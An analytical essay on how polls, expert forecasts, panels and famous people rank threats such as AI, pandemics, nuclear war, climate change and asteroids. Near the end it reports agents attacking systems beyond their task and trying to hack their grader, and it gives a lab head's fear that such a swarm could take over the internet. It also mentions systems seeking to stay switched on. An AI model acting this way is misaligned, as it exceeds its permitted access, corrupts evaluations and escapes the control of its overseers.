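|---|---|---|
| Monitoring asteroids that could hit Earth | 62 | 60 |
| Monitoring Earth's climate | 63 | 50 |
| Basic research about space | 47 | 40 |
| Sending astronauts to the Moon | 13 | 12 |
| Sending astronauts to Mars | 18 | 11 |

Asteroids came first in 2023 because support for monitoring the climate fell by 13 points while support for monitoring asteroids held steady. Democrats and Republicans also agree about asteroids. In 2018, 63% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans made asteroids a top priority, while 78% and 44% respectively did so for climate, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans Believe It Is Essential That the U.S. Remain a...* (2018). Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of Space* (2023) reports that the figures for asteroids were 64% and 57% five years later, and that only 30% of Republicans still made climate monitoring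 a top priority.

This doesn't mean Americans think asteroids are the greatest danger. Pew's list left out pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI, since NASA isn't responsible for them, so respondents were comparing asteroids with things like Moon landings. In the British poll, which included the other threats, asteroids ranked below the bees. Pew also didn't mention what anything would cost.

Mike Haridopolos, the chairman of the House space subcommittee, still cited Pew's 60% figure in his opening remarks at a May 2025 hearing, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). Pew's ranking is the relevant one for a committee that oversees NASA, because its members have to choose between the agency's missions, not between asteroids and pandemics.

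### How to read a "biggest threat" headline

- Check what people were comparing. A poll about a single threat can't show that it is the biggest, and on a list the result depends on what else is there and how many answers people may give.
- Look for the exact verb. In June 2026, 27% of voters thought AI extinction likely, and in September, 73% of adults told Quinnipiac University Poll they were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Opinion may have moved over the summer, but most of that gap probably comes from the questions.
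- See which answers the headline adds together. The Express Tribune reported in September 2026 that about two-thirds of Americans warned of "moderate risk" from AI. Only 26% had chosen "moderate", and the rest had picked a stronger answer.
- Find out how people could say they didn't know. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that on some AI questions around a fifth of people choose "not sure". On YouGov's September 2025 list, "don't know" got 14%, two points more than AI.
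- Trust a change over time only if the same pollster used the same question. YouGov's finding that liberals have become more worried about AI since 2023 passes this test.

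## Expert surveys and forecasts: how specialists order the same threats

Specialists have usually thought about these dangers for much longer than the people who answer polls, and many explain how they reached their estimates. They still disagree about the order, partly for the same reasons that poll results differ. Some consider the next five years and others the whole century, and some count only extinction while others count any disaster that kills a million people.

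### Ord's estimates and how he revised them

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave AI with goals its makers did not intend a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, and asteroids 1 in 1 million. He rounded most of these to the nearest factor of ten, so they show only large differences between threats and can't rank nuclear war against climate change.

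In his February 2024 talk, Ord revisited all of these threats except asteroids. He gave no new numbers, because none had changed much compared with the rounding, but he said climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen. For pandemics and AI, he described changes in both directions.

Ord had two reasons for lowering his estimate of the climate risk. Emissions now looked likely to follow a path between the two lowest of the four scenarios that scientists had been using, and the likely range of warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide had narrowed. In Ord's view, the first change made the danger smaller, because people had cut emissions below what they would have been, while the second showed that extreme warming had been less likely all along. A threat can therefore fall in an expert's ranking solely because of new evidence.

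Nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and because New START, the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026. Ord thought stockpiles would most likely grow as a result. Larger stockpiles would weaken his argument for a low risk estimate, which rested partly on the size of current arsenals.

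Experts had expected the first Covid vaccine to take at least two years, but scientists had produced several within one. However, risky research on pathogens was continuing much as before, and language models might help people make biological weapons. On AI, Ord thought the race between the largest technology companies had made things worse and new interest from governments had made them better. He called the shift to language models mixed. These systems had learned a great deal about human values from human writing and were not inherently agents that pursue goals, but he expected that people would be able to build agents out of them, as companies have since done.

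### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Ord's numbers are one person's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, tried to get past this by having many people debate the same questions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who wrote about it with the institute, the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions over short periods. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the institute's founders, popularised the term "superforecaster". *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Tetlock had identified a few volunteers who regularly out-predicted the others in research funded by American intelligence.

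The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, beside Ord's figures. For each threat, the third column uses only estimates from specialists in that subject.

| Threat | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
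| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |

All three columns rank AI first. The superforecasters put nuclear war second and engineered pathogens a long way behind, while the specialists' medians reverse that order. No single group produced the specialists' ranking, though, since biologists supplied one row and nuclear experts another. If each group worries most about its own subject, the column will make every threat look large without showing much about their order.

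Ord's definition also covers more than extinction, which should raise his estimates. Even so, he gave nuclear war a lower figure than the nuclear specialists did.

The superforecasters ranked AI first as a cause of extinction, but for a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, they put nuclear war first, at 4%, and AI second, at 2%. The specialists still put AI ahead of nuclear war, by 12% to 8%. People often quote the tournament as evidence that forecasters think AI is the greatest danger, without mentioning that the superforecasters ranked nuclear war higher for mass death.

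#### Debate did not close the gap

The organisers put experts and superforecasters together in teams and offered cash prizes for accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, they hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would make the two groups converge. After months of argument, the AI specialists' median estimate of the risk of extinction was still more than seven times the superforecasters'.

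Missing information probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because people who had overlooked a fact or an argument should have changed their views once somebody pointed it out. The two groups seem to have started from different assumptions about how often to expect unprecedented events, and neither seems to have found the other's assumptions convincing.

#### How the forecasts have held up

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Its clearest finding is that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across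 that and three other tests of AI, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

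Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. That is a reason to trust a group's median more than any one person's estimate, including Ord's, at least for forecasts a few years ahead.

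The superforecasters' misses on AI do not by themselves discredit their low estimate of the chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their views on long-term risk and found correlations close to zero for every threat. Underestimating a mathematics result is a mistake about how quickly AI improves, while the chance of extinction also depends on whether capable systems would turn out dangerous and whether people could stop them. Still, anyone whose low estimate rested on expecting slow progress now has a reason to raise it.

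### From a century to ten years

Most of these estimates cover a century. A government planning a budget cares more about the next decade, and the threats may rank differently over that period.

Ord's estimates cover the century from 2020. If the annual risk is constant, his 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic implies about 1 in 300 (0.33%) for the decade to 2030, and his 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war implies about 1 in 10,000 (0.01%).

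AI doesn't work like this, because the danger Ord described comes from systems nobody had built in 2020. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If the danger begins only with AGI, somebody builds AGI within the century, and any catastrophe follows soon afterwards, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is Ord's 10% multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives by 2030. The tournament included a similar question, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

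| Threat | Whole century | To 2030, with the experts' 9% | To 2030, with the superforecasters' 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With Ord's estimates of how dangerous each threat is unchanged, AI stays first under the experts' timing, but pandemics overtake it under the superforecasters' timing. Pandemics rank first if the chance of AGI by 2030 is below about 3.3%. The pandemic figure of 0.33% is probably too high for the first decade, since the risk should grow as biotechnology becomes easier to use, but even half of it would exceed the 0.1% for AI under the superforecasters' timing. The ten-year order therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves, which the tournament's forecasters have predicted badly so far.

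This also helps explain why some recent estimates look so much higher than the tournament's, since someone who expects AI to surpass people within a few years will put most of the century's risk in the next ten years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anderson notes that this is over three times what the AI specialists gave for the rest of the century.

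A forecast over a shorter period doesn't always give a lower probability, because the definition of a catastrophe can change as well. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe in that period if companies and governments carried on as usual.

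That is about seven times the tournament's 3%, over a period about one-fifteenth as long. The two estimates are compatible because a catastrophe in the Delphi study could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a panel member may have been thinking mainly of one kind of harm, and it is much easier to imagine AI causing losses on that scale than causing human extinction.

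### Panels that count other harms

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, publishes a Global Risks Report each January. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, the 2026 edition is a survey of more than 900 experts worldwide. The forum asks them how severe various risks would be over the next two and ten years. The report covers anything that could do serious damage across many countries, so most of the risks listed fall far short of extinction.

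The forum's rankings can move quickly, as the focusing-event theory predicts. In January 2020, just before Covid spread around the world, infectious diseases ranked tenth on the list of risks by impact, and a year later they ranked first. That jump was much bigger than the shift in British opinion on extinction, perhaps because the forum's experts were judging the kind of damage they had just watched a pandemic do.

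More recently, the experts have worried about false information. According to a paper in *The Lancet*, quoted in HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026), the forum and the United Nations have both ranked it as a greater short-term threat than extreme weather or war between states. The forum's 2026 report also shows how the time limit affects a real panel's rankings. The experts ranked harmful outcomes of AI 30th over two years and fifth over ten, the largest climb of any risk. Extreme weather came first over ten years.

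#### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026, a commission that *The Lancet* had set up almost four years earlier published a list of 17 threats to health this century. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commission's members gave only two of them "extinction potential": nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons. Climate change and natural pandemics were on the list but did not get that label.

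With no past extinction to model, the commission based the extinction odds in its report on expert opinion and the 2022 tournament, as Anderson explains. For AI, it repeated the tournament's figures of 0.4% and 3%. Citing the commission and the tournament as two groups that agree about AI therefore partly counts the same forecasters twice. The tournament's figures also cover extinction from AI generally, while the commission's entry is about malicious use.

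For the other 15 threats, the commission used disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which count the years of healthy life that people lose to illness, disability and early death. It estimated how many DALYs each threat would cause between 2025 and 2100 in a good future and in a bad one, and treated the difference as the loss that policy could prevent. Every threat exceeded a billion DALYs, about twice the toll of Covid. Obesity came first with 23.1 billion, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality. The figures overlap because one person can suffer from several of these problems, so Dockrill warns against adding them up.

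A rough calculation shows how obesity can outrank human extinction on this measure. If eight billion people have about 40 healthy years left each, they would lose about 320 billion healthy years in an extinction. A 3% chance of extinction is an expected loss of about 10 billion healthy years, less than half the figure for obesity, and a 0.4% chance is about 1.3 billion. Ord would reject this calculation because it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, and he sees the loss of those lives as much of what makes extinction so bad.

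#### Who decides what is on the list

The commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory end humanity, but it left them out because they were so unlikely before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the risk.

Other panels have included asteroids. Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) says a separate group of experts chose them as one of five major threats, alongside climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction and the use of AI in military decisions. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reviewed asteroids and comets among six threats for work under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, a law about risks to human civilisation. A panel asking where health policy can do the most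 good has little reason to include asteroids, but a government deciding what to prepare for may well want to.

"AI" also means something different on each list. Ord's figure covers AI with goals of its own, the Lancet Commission's entry covers people misusing AI, and the Earth Commission's experts were writing about military uses of AI. Two panels can therefore both rank AI near the top while disagreeing about what the danger is.

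### The Doomsday Clock

The best-known expert judgement is the Doomsday Clock, which gives a single time rather than a ranking of threats. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had helped to build the first atomic bombs, put the clock on its cover in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for catastrophe. Its editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands until his death in 1973. Since then a board of scientists and security specialists has set the time by discussing the year's events, without a formula, and consulting the magazine's sponsors, who include Nobel laureates.

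For its first 60 years, the Doomsday Clock was mainly about nuclear war. In 2007 the board that sets it added climate change, moved the hands from seven minutes to midnight to five, and mentioned the dangers of new developments in the life sciences. The board added AI more gradually, as one of several new technologies, and AI was prominent in the January 2024 statement. In January 2026 the board set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been, compared with 89 seconds the year before and 17 minutes in 1991, when the Cold War was ending.

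The Doomsday Clock's single time can't show which threat the board fears most, and it is hard to compare with earlier ones because the board now considers more threats. In 1953 the clock stood at two minutes to midnight because the United States and the Soviet Union were testing hydrogen bombs. The 2026 time is closer to midnight, but it also takes in climate change, biological threats and AI, so it doesn't follow that nuclear war is now more likely than it was then. The board explains what moved the hands in the statement it publishes each year.

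### Voters and AI researchers

Experts don't always see more danger in AI than the public does. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks, ranging from loss of privacy and financial instability to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. The experts had recently published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences.

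Voters rated the existential risks from AI as more likely than the experts did. They also rated the 18 scenarios as a whole higher for both likelihood and impact, so some of the gap may be a general pessimism about AI that has little to do with extinction. Both groups ordered the AI risks in much the same way, judging existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging if they happened. Voters also wanted slower AI development. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the experts were complacent about technology they were building or the voters were alarmed by vivid subjects such as terrorism.

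This is consistent with the polls in which AI comes last of the five threats, because a voter can give AI a higher chance of ending humanity than a machine-learning researcher does and still think nuclear war likelier. The machine-learning researchers were also a different kind of expert from those in the tournament, whose organisers recruited people for their knowledge of risk. That is partly why "experts" rank AI first in one study and play it down in another.

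### How much weight these rankings can bear

The people who answer expert surveys may not be typical of their field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers, offering each a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, and 120 (1.5%) took part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports 111 responses from 1,090 emails, about 10%. Researchers who already care about AI risk may be more likely to reply, and so may those who find the subject irritating.

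The mix of respondents matters because the groups differ so much. Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. AI safety researchers averaged 1.6 and people in industry 3.6. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field had access to, and a few more or fewer of them would have changed the overall result. Field's finding that views fall into two clusters depends less on the mix. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that can always be switched off, and people in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own.

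The least worried experts were the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety, but the most worried knew standard machine-learning concepts slightly less well. Of all the experts, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or only heard of it. This is the argument that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining AI safety concepts better would help. The survey can't show that learning about them makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

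Much larger surveys reduce the problem of small samples but not that of self-selection. AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of researchers who published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 40% of them gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objection that this preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention from AI's existing harms, such as discrimination and threats to privacy. The critics are objecting more to how people use the figure than to the figure itself. Their objection is also hard to reconcile with experts' answers when researchers ask about many risks together. The experts in the 2024 comparison rated ethical and economic risks as likelier than existential ones, and the Delphi panel put inequality and unemployment among the five risks that stayed above a 10% chance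 of catastrophe even with sensible precautions.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has a track record on events that have never happened. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a probability was "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The tournament's results partly support him, because forecasters' accuracy about the next few years gave the institute no basis for judging whose view of 2100 to believe.

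A RAND team that shared these doubts tried a method without probabilities. According to an essay in Scientific American by one of its members, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set aside whether AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change as possible means, and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Unlike a gut feeling, this reasoning can be checked step by step. However, it covers only the routes the team thought of, and it doesn't show whether AI should rank above or below an asteroid.

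The numbers can be wrong by a wide margin and still be useful for that comparison. The superforecasters' 0.4% for AI, the lowest AI estimate in the tournament table, is 4,000 times Ord's figure for asteroids. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, AI would still rank above asteroids. The estimates for nuclear war and engineered pandemics are much closer together, so a different panel or definition is enough to reverse their order.

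## Public statements: how famous people's lists of threats have changed

Unlike the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, a famous person can name a new greatest danger in a single post and never explain why it replaced the old one. The astronomer Carl Sagan, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates all warned the public about more than one threat in dated articles, interviews, posts and books. The dates make it possible to compare each change with what came just before it, which might be new evidence, an outbreak or war, a business or charitable interest, or only an interviewer's question.

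People remember these four figures' warnings partly because the warnings changed, so we can't tell from their records how often famous people change their minds. We also can't tell whether the public followed them, which would take experiments. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a famous person's headline ranking can change when their opinion hasn't.

### Sagan: nuclear winter, then asteroids

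On 30 October 1983, *Parade* ran Carl Sagan's *Nuclear Winter* as its cover story. The Sunday newspaper supplement went to more than 10 million Americans, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Sagan (1983) wrote that nuclear war carried "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species" and concluded that no issue was more important or more urgent.

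New evidence had come first. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and Sagan's team could measure how the dust warmed the air while cooling the ground. The team then calculated the same effect for volcanic eruptions on Earth, and the results matched temperature records. Next, they applied the method to nuclear war. Paul Crutzen and John Birks had already pointed out how much smoke burning cities would produce. In the team's standard case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures over most land fell to –25°C and stayed below freezing for months. A war with only 100 megatons, all over cities, was almost as bad.

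Sagan ranked nuclear war higher because his estimate of its consequences had changed, although the weapons were the same as before. He conceded that he might have left out something important, and modelling teams still disagree about the smoke from such a war. Forty years later, Ord reached a much lower estimate of the risk of extinction.

Sagan also had a political aim. In a longer essay for people who worked on policy, Sagan (1983) discussed cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. A critical article in Reason, *Nuclear Winter* (1985), described him as "the star of a media campaign" for causes such as a freeze on nuclear weapons. He had planned the publicity. The *Parade* article came out on the eve of a two-day conference in Washington, where he told scientists and reporters that he wished his findings were "only a ghost story", according to Fellman's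 *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. A scientist's campaigning is a reason to check the calculations, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Sagan kept warning about nuclear war after the Cold War had ended and most Americans had relaxed. Sagan and Turco (1993) argued in *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era* that the remaining arsenals were large enough to be a serious threat, and that new nuclear states would have shorter warning times and more temptation to strike first.

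Sagan turned to asteroids at about the same time. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he accepted that humanity would eventually need to be able to deflect them. But the same technology could also push an asteroid towards Earth, and he thought such misuse was the greater danger for the time being.

### Hawking: different questions, different answers

Hawking's list seems to have changed more often than anyone else's. The January 2007 remarks in the table come from Dialogue Earth's *Hawking warns of catastrophic dangers of climate change*, and the December 2014 remarks come from the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. For 2016, the January remarks come from Physics Today's *Earth faces almost certain disaster thanks to humans, says Hawking* (2016), the May remarks from Robinson's *Stephen Hawking* (2016), and the December remarks from CSER's *Hawking on existential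 risk, inequality, and humility* (2016). The last row comes from the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018).

| Date | Occasion | Dangers he named |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Doomsday Clock event in London | Nuclear weapons, climate change |
| December 2014 | Interview, asked about his new speech software | AI |
| January 2016 | Remarks on the next 1,000 to 10,000 years | Nuclear war, global warming, engineered viruses |
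| May 2016 | Interview, asked about Donald Trump | Runaway climate change |
| December 2016 | Newspaper article on inequality | Climate change, overpopulation, epidemics and other mostly environmental dangers |
| October 2018 | Last book, published after his death | Asteroid collision, climate change, AI |

The occasion explains much of this. Hawking spoke about nuclear weapons and climate change at an event where the clock's board had just added climate change to its reasons for the clock's setting. He told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" after a question about the system he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI. The warning was reported worldwide, but he probably would not have given it that day in an interview about black holes.

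In the May 2016 interview, Hawking could not explain Trump's rise and called him a demagogue. He also said, "A more immediate danger is runaway climate change." Robinson's article turned these answers into a ranking, with a headline that one thing threatened people more than Donald Trump. In his last book, Hawking used almost the same sentence to compare climate change with an asteroid collision. He put the collision first because humanity has no defence against one, but added that the last big one was about 66 million years ago.

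The World Economic Forum's summary of Hawking's book lists an asteroid collision as "threat number one" and climate change as the more immediate danger. Hawking was largely repeating what he had said in 2016, but someone who saw only the headlines would conclude that he had moved from climate change in 2016 to asteroids in 2018. He had ranked the threats by both size and immediacy in one answer.

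According to Fortune (2018), Hawking gave humanity about 1,000 years on Earth in late 2016 and only 100 years six months later, citing climate change, "overdue" asteroid strikes, population growth and epidemics. The change is hard to defend, because none of these dangers grew tenfold in half a year. Asteroids strike more or less at random, so a long gap since the last big impact doesn't make another one more likely. His advice that people should settle in space stayed the same. Varsity's *Hawking warns that humanity faces disaster from man-made threats* reports that he had also advised particular care over the next hundred years, because self-sustaining colonies would take at least that long to build. His dates make most sense as a way of adding urgency to his advice to settle in space.

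### Musk: AI, birth rates and AI again

In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, recommended Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The following year he helped to found OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. According to Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Musk, an early investor in the company, ranked AI above climate change because climate change was bad but "not going to kill everyone", whereas AI could.

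By the end of 2021, Musk was talking about falling birth rates instead. At a *Wall Street Journal* event that December, he counted them among the greatest dangers to civilisation (Hou, 2021, *Elon Musk believes 'civilization will crumble' if people don't have more babies*). The following July, after the news site Insider revealed that he had fathered two more children, he responded by calling a collapsing birth rate "the biggest danger civilization faces by far". In August he posted that it was a much bigger risk than global warming (Fortune, 2022).

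It is hard to find new evidence behind this change. American births had gone up in 2021, as Botros (2022) pointed out, and in CNN's *Elon Musk thinks the population will collapse. Demographers say it's not happening* (2022), specialists disagree with him. Selling cars doesn't explain it either, because a maker of electric cars has a reason to keep people worried about the climate. The July post looks more like a reply to a news story about his own family, although he had already been making the same argument for months.

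Musk could consistently think that AI is likelier to kill everyone and that low birth rates are likelier to ruin societies. Taken literally, "by far" ranks birth rates above AI, but he was talking about risks to civilisation. A falling birth rate would take generations to cause its damage and would leave many people alive. He also never withdrew his warning about AI.

Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, so this time he had an obvious new reason to worry. He also had an obvious business interest. He had already left OpenAI, and in 2023 he started a rival, xAI, which was behind and would have benefited from a pause. His public record fits either motive, or both. Axios reports his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as around 20%.

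### Gates: pandemics and the climate memo

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, warned in a 2015 TED talk that if anything killed more than ten million people in the coming decades, it would probably be a virus rather than a war. The talk followed the West African Ebola epidemic, which Gates used as evidence that the world was unprepared. His foundation also spends much of its money on infectious disease, so he knew the subject well and had a stake in it. Covid made his warning look prescient five years later. An earlier concern of his has held up less well. In 2009, according to Fortune, he was among the billionaires who thought overpopulation would be society's downfall.

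On 28 October 2025, shortly before the United Nations climate summit in Brazil, Gates published a 17-page memo, *Three tough truths about climate* (Gates, 2025). He rejected what he called the doomsday view, writing that climate change would have serious consequences, above all in poor countries, but would "not lead to humanity's demise".

As evidence, Gates noted that the International Energy Agency now expected the world to emit 30 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2040, down from the 50 billion it had expected ten years earlier. He put the likely warming by 2100 at 2°C to 3°C. Ord had lowered his estimate of climate risk in 2024 partly for the same reason. The climate scholar Mike Hulme had argued along these lines for years, and in *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’* (Hulme, 2025) he agreed that the risk was real but not existential.

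Aid cuts explain why Gates wrote the memo that autumn better than falling emissions forecasts do. Rich countries were reducing aid, and Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, was going to have 25% less money over the next five years. Gates wanted leaders to stop climate spending from crowding out health, his foundation's main work. He also had money in clean energy through Breakthrough Energy, an investment platform he founded in 2015, and the memo recommended many of its companies by name. His advice to worry less about short-term emissions targets and more about new technology and health suited both his charity and his investments. He founded both because he already believed in the work, so this overlap doesn't make the advice insincere.

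In the memo, Gates wrote that poverty and disease hurt poor people more than climate change does. This ranks threats by present suffering, much as the Lancet Commission does. It is narrower than a reversal of his views, though readers who knew his 2021 book, *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster*, could easily take it for one. He told reporters that he would accept another 0.1°C of warming to get rid of malaria, according to SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025), but the memo also called every tenth of a degree of warming prevented "hugely beneficial". In *How to Measure Climate Progress*, the climate economist Gernot Wagner compared the memo to a Rorschach test, because anybody could quote the parts they liked.

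### Statements with many signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ..." (quoted in full in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Hundreds of researchers and business leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

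The word "alongside" groups AI with two dangers that most people already took seriously, without ranking the three, so people who disagreed about the order could sign the same sentence. Climate change and asteroids are missing, but "such as" means that nobody had to reject them to sign. The signatories also requested nothing specific, whereas those who signed the letter two months earlier had asked companies to stop work. That probably made it easier for the heads of those companies to sign the statement. In a poll that July, 70% of American voters agreed with it.

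The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 was much more demanding. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, organised it. The signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

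Many signatories came from outside AI, including Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. A gap between liberals and conservatives on the issue had still opened by 2026, though a list like this should have prevented it if voters follow leaders they trust. Perhaps few people noticed who had signed, or a president's opinion matters more to voters than a long list of names.

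### The warnings of September 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned about AI for years without asking anyone to slow down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a 38-page essay from January in which he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". By September he wanted AI development to slow down.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly of OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote of AI that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Evan Hubinger, who gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade the same week, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other specialists ranked AI lower. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI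 Labs, has called an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Four days later, the heads of the largest laboratories all spoke within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay asking for slower development. An hour later Musk posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction. Berkowitz adds that Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the letter of March 2023.

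In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

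Amodei gave evidence for his change of mind, as Sagan did. But by then Coxon's resignation was all over the news, and members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections. Berkowitz suggests that slowing down voluntarily may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Amodei wrote that his view had formed over the last few months, which is plausible because the essay is 3,800 words long and includes a three-step plan. The resignation may have determined when he published and had little influence on what he thought.

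The four did not rank AI against other threats either. Amodei brought up nuclear weapons to offer the treaties that capped missile numbers as a model for limits on AI, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

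Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that it makes commercial sense for AI companies to warn that their products might kill people. He reasons that the companies need enormous investment, that investors want the most powerful technology in history, and that a technology able to end civilisation should also be able to do routine work such as answering emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise thinks that such warnings attract the press and impress investors.

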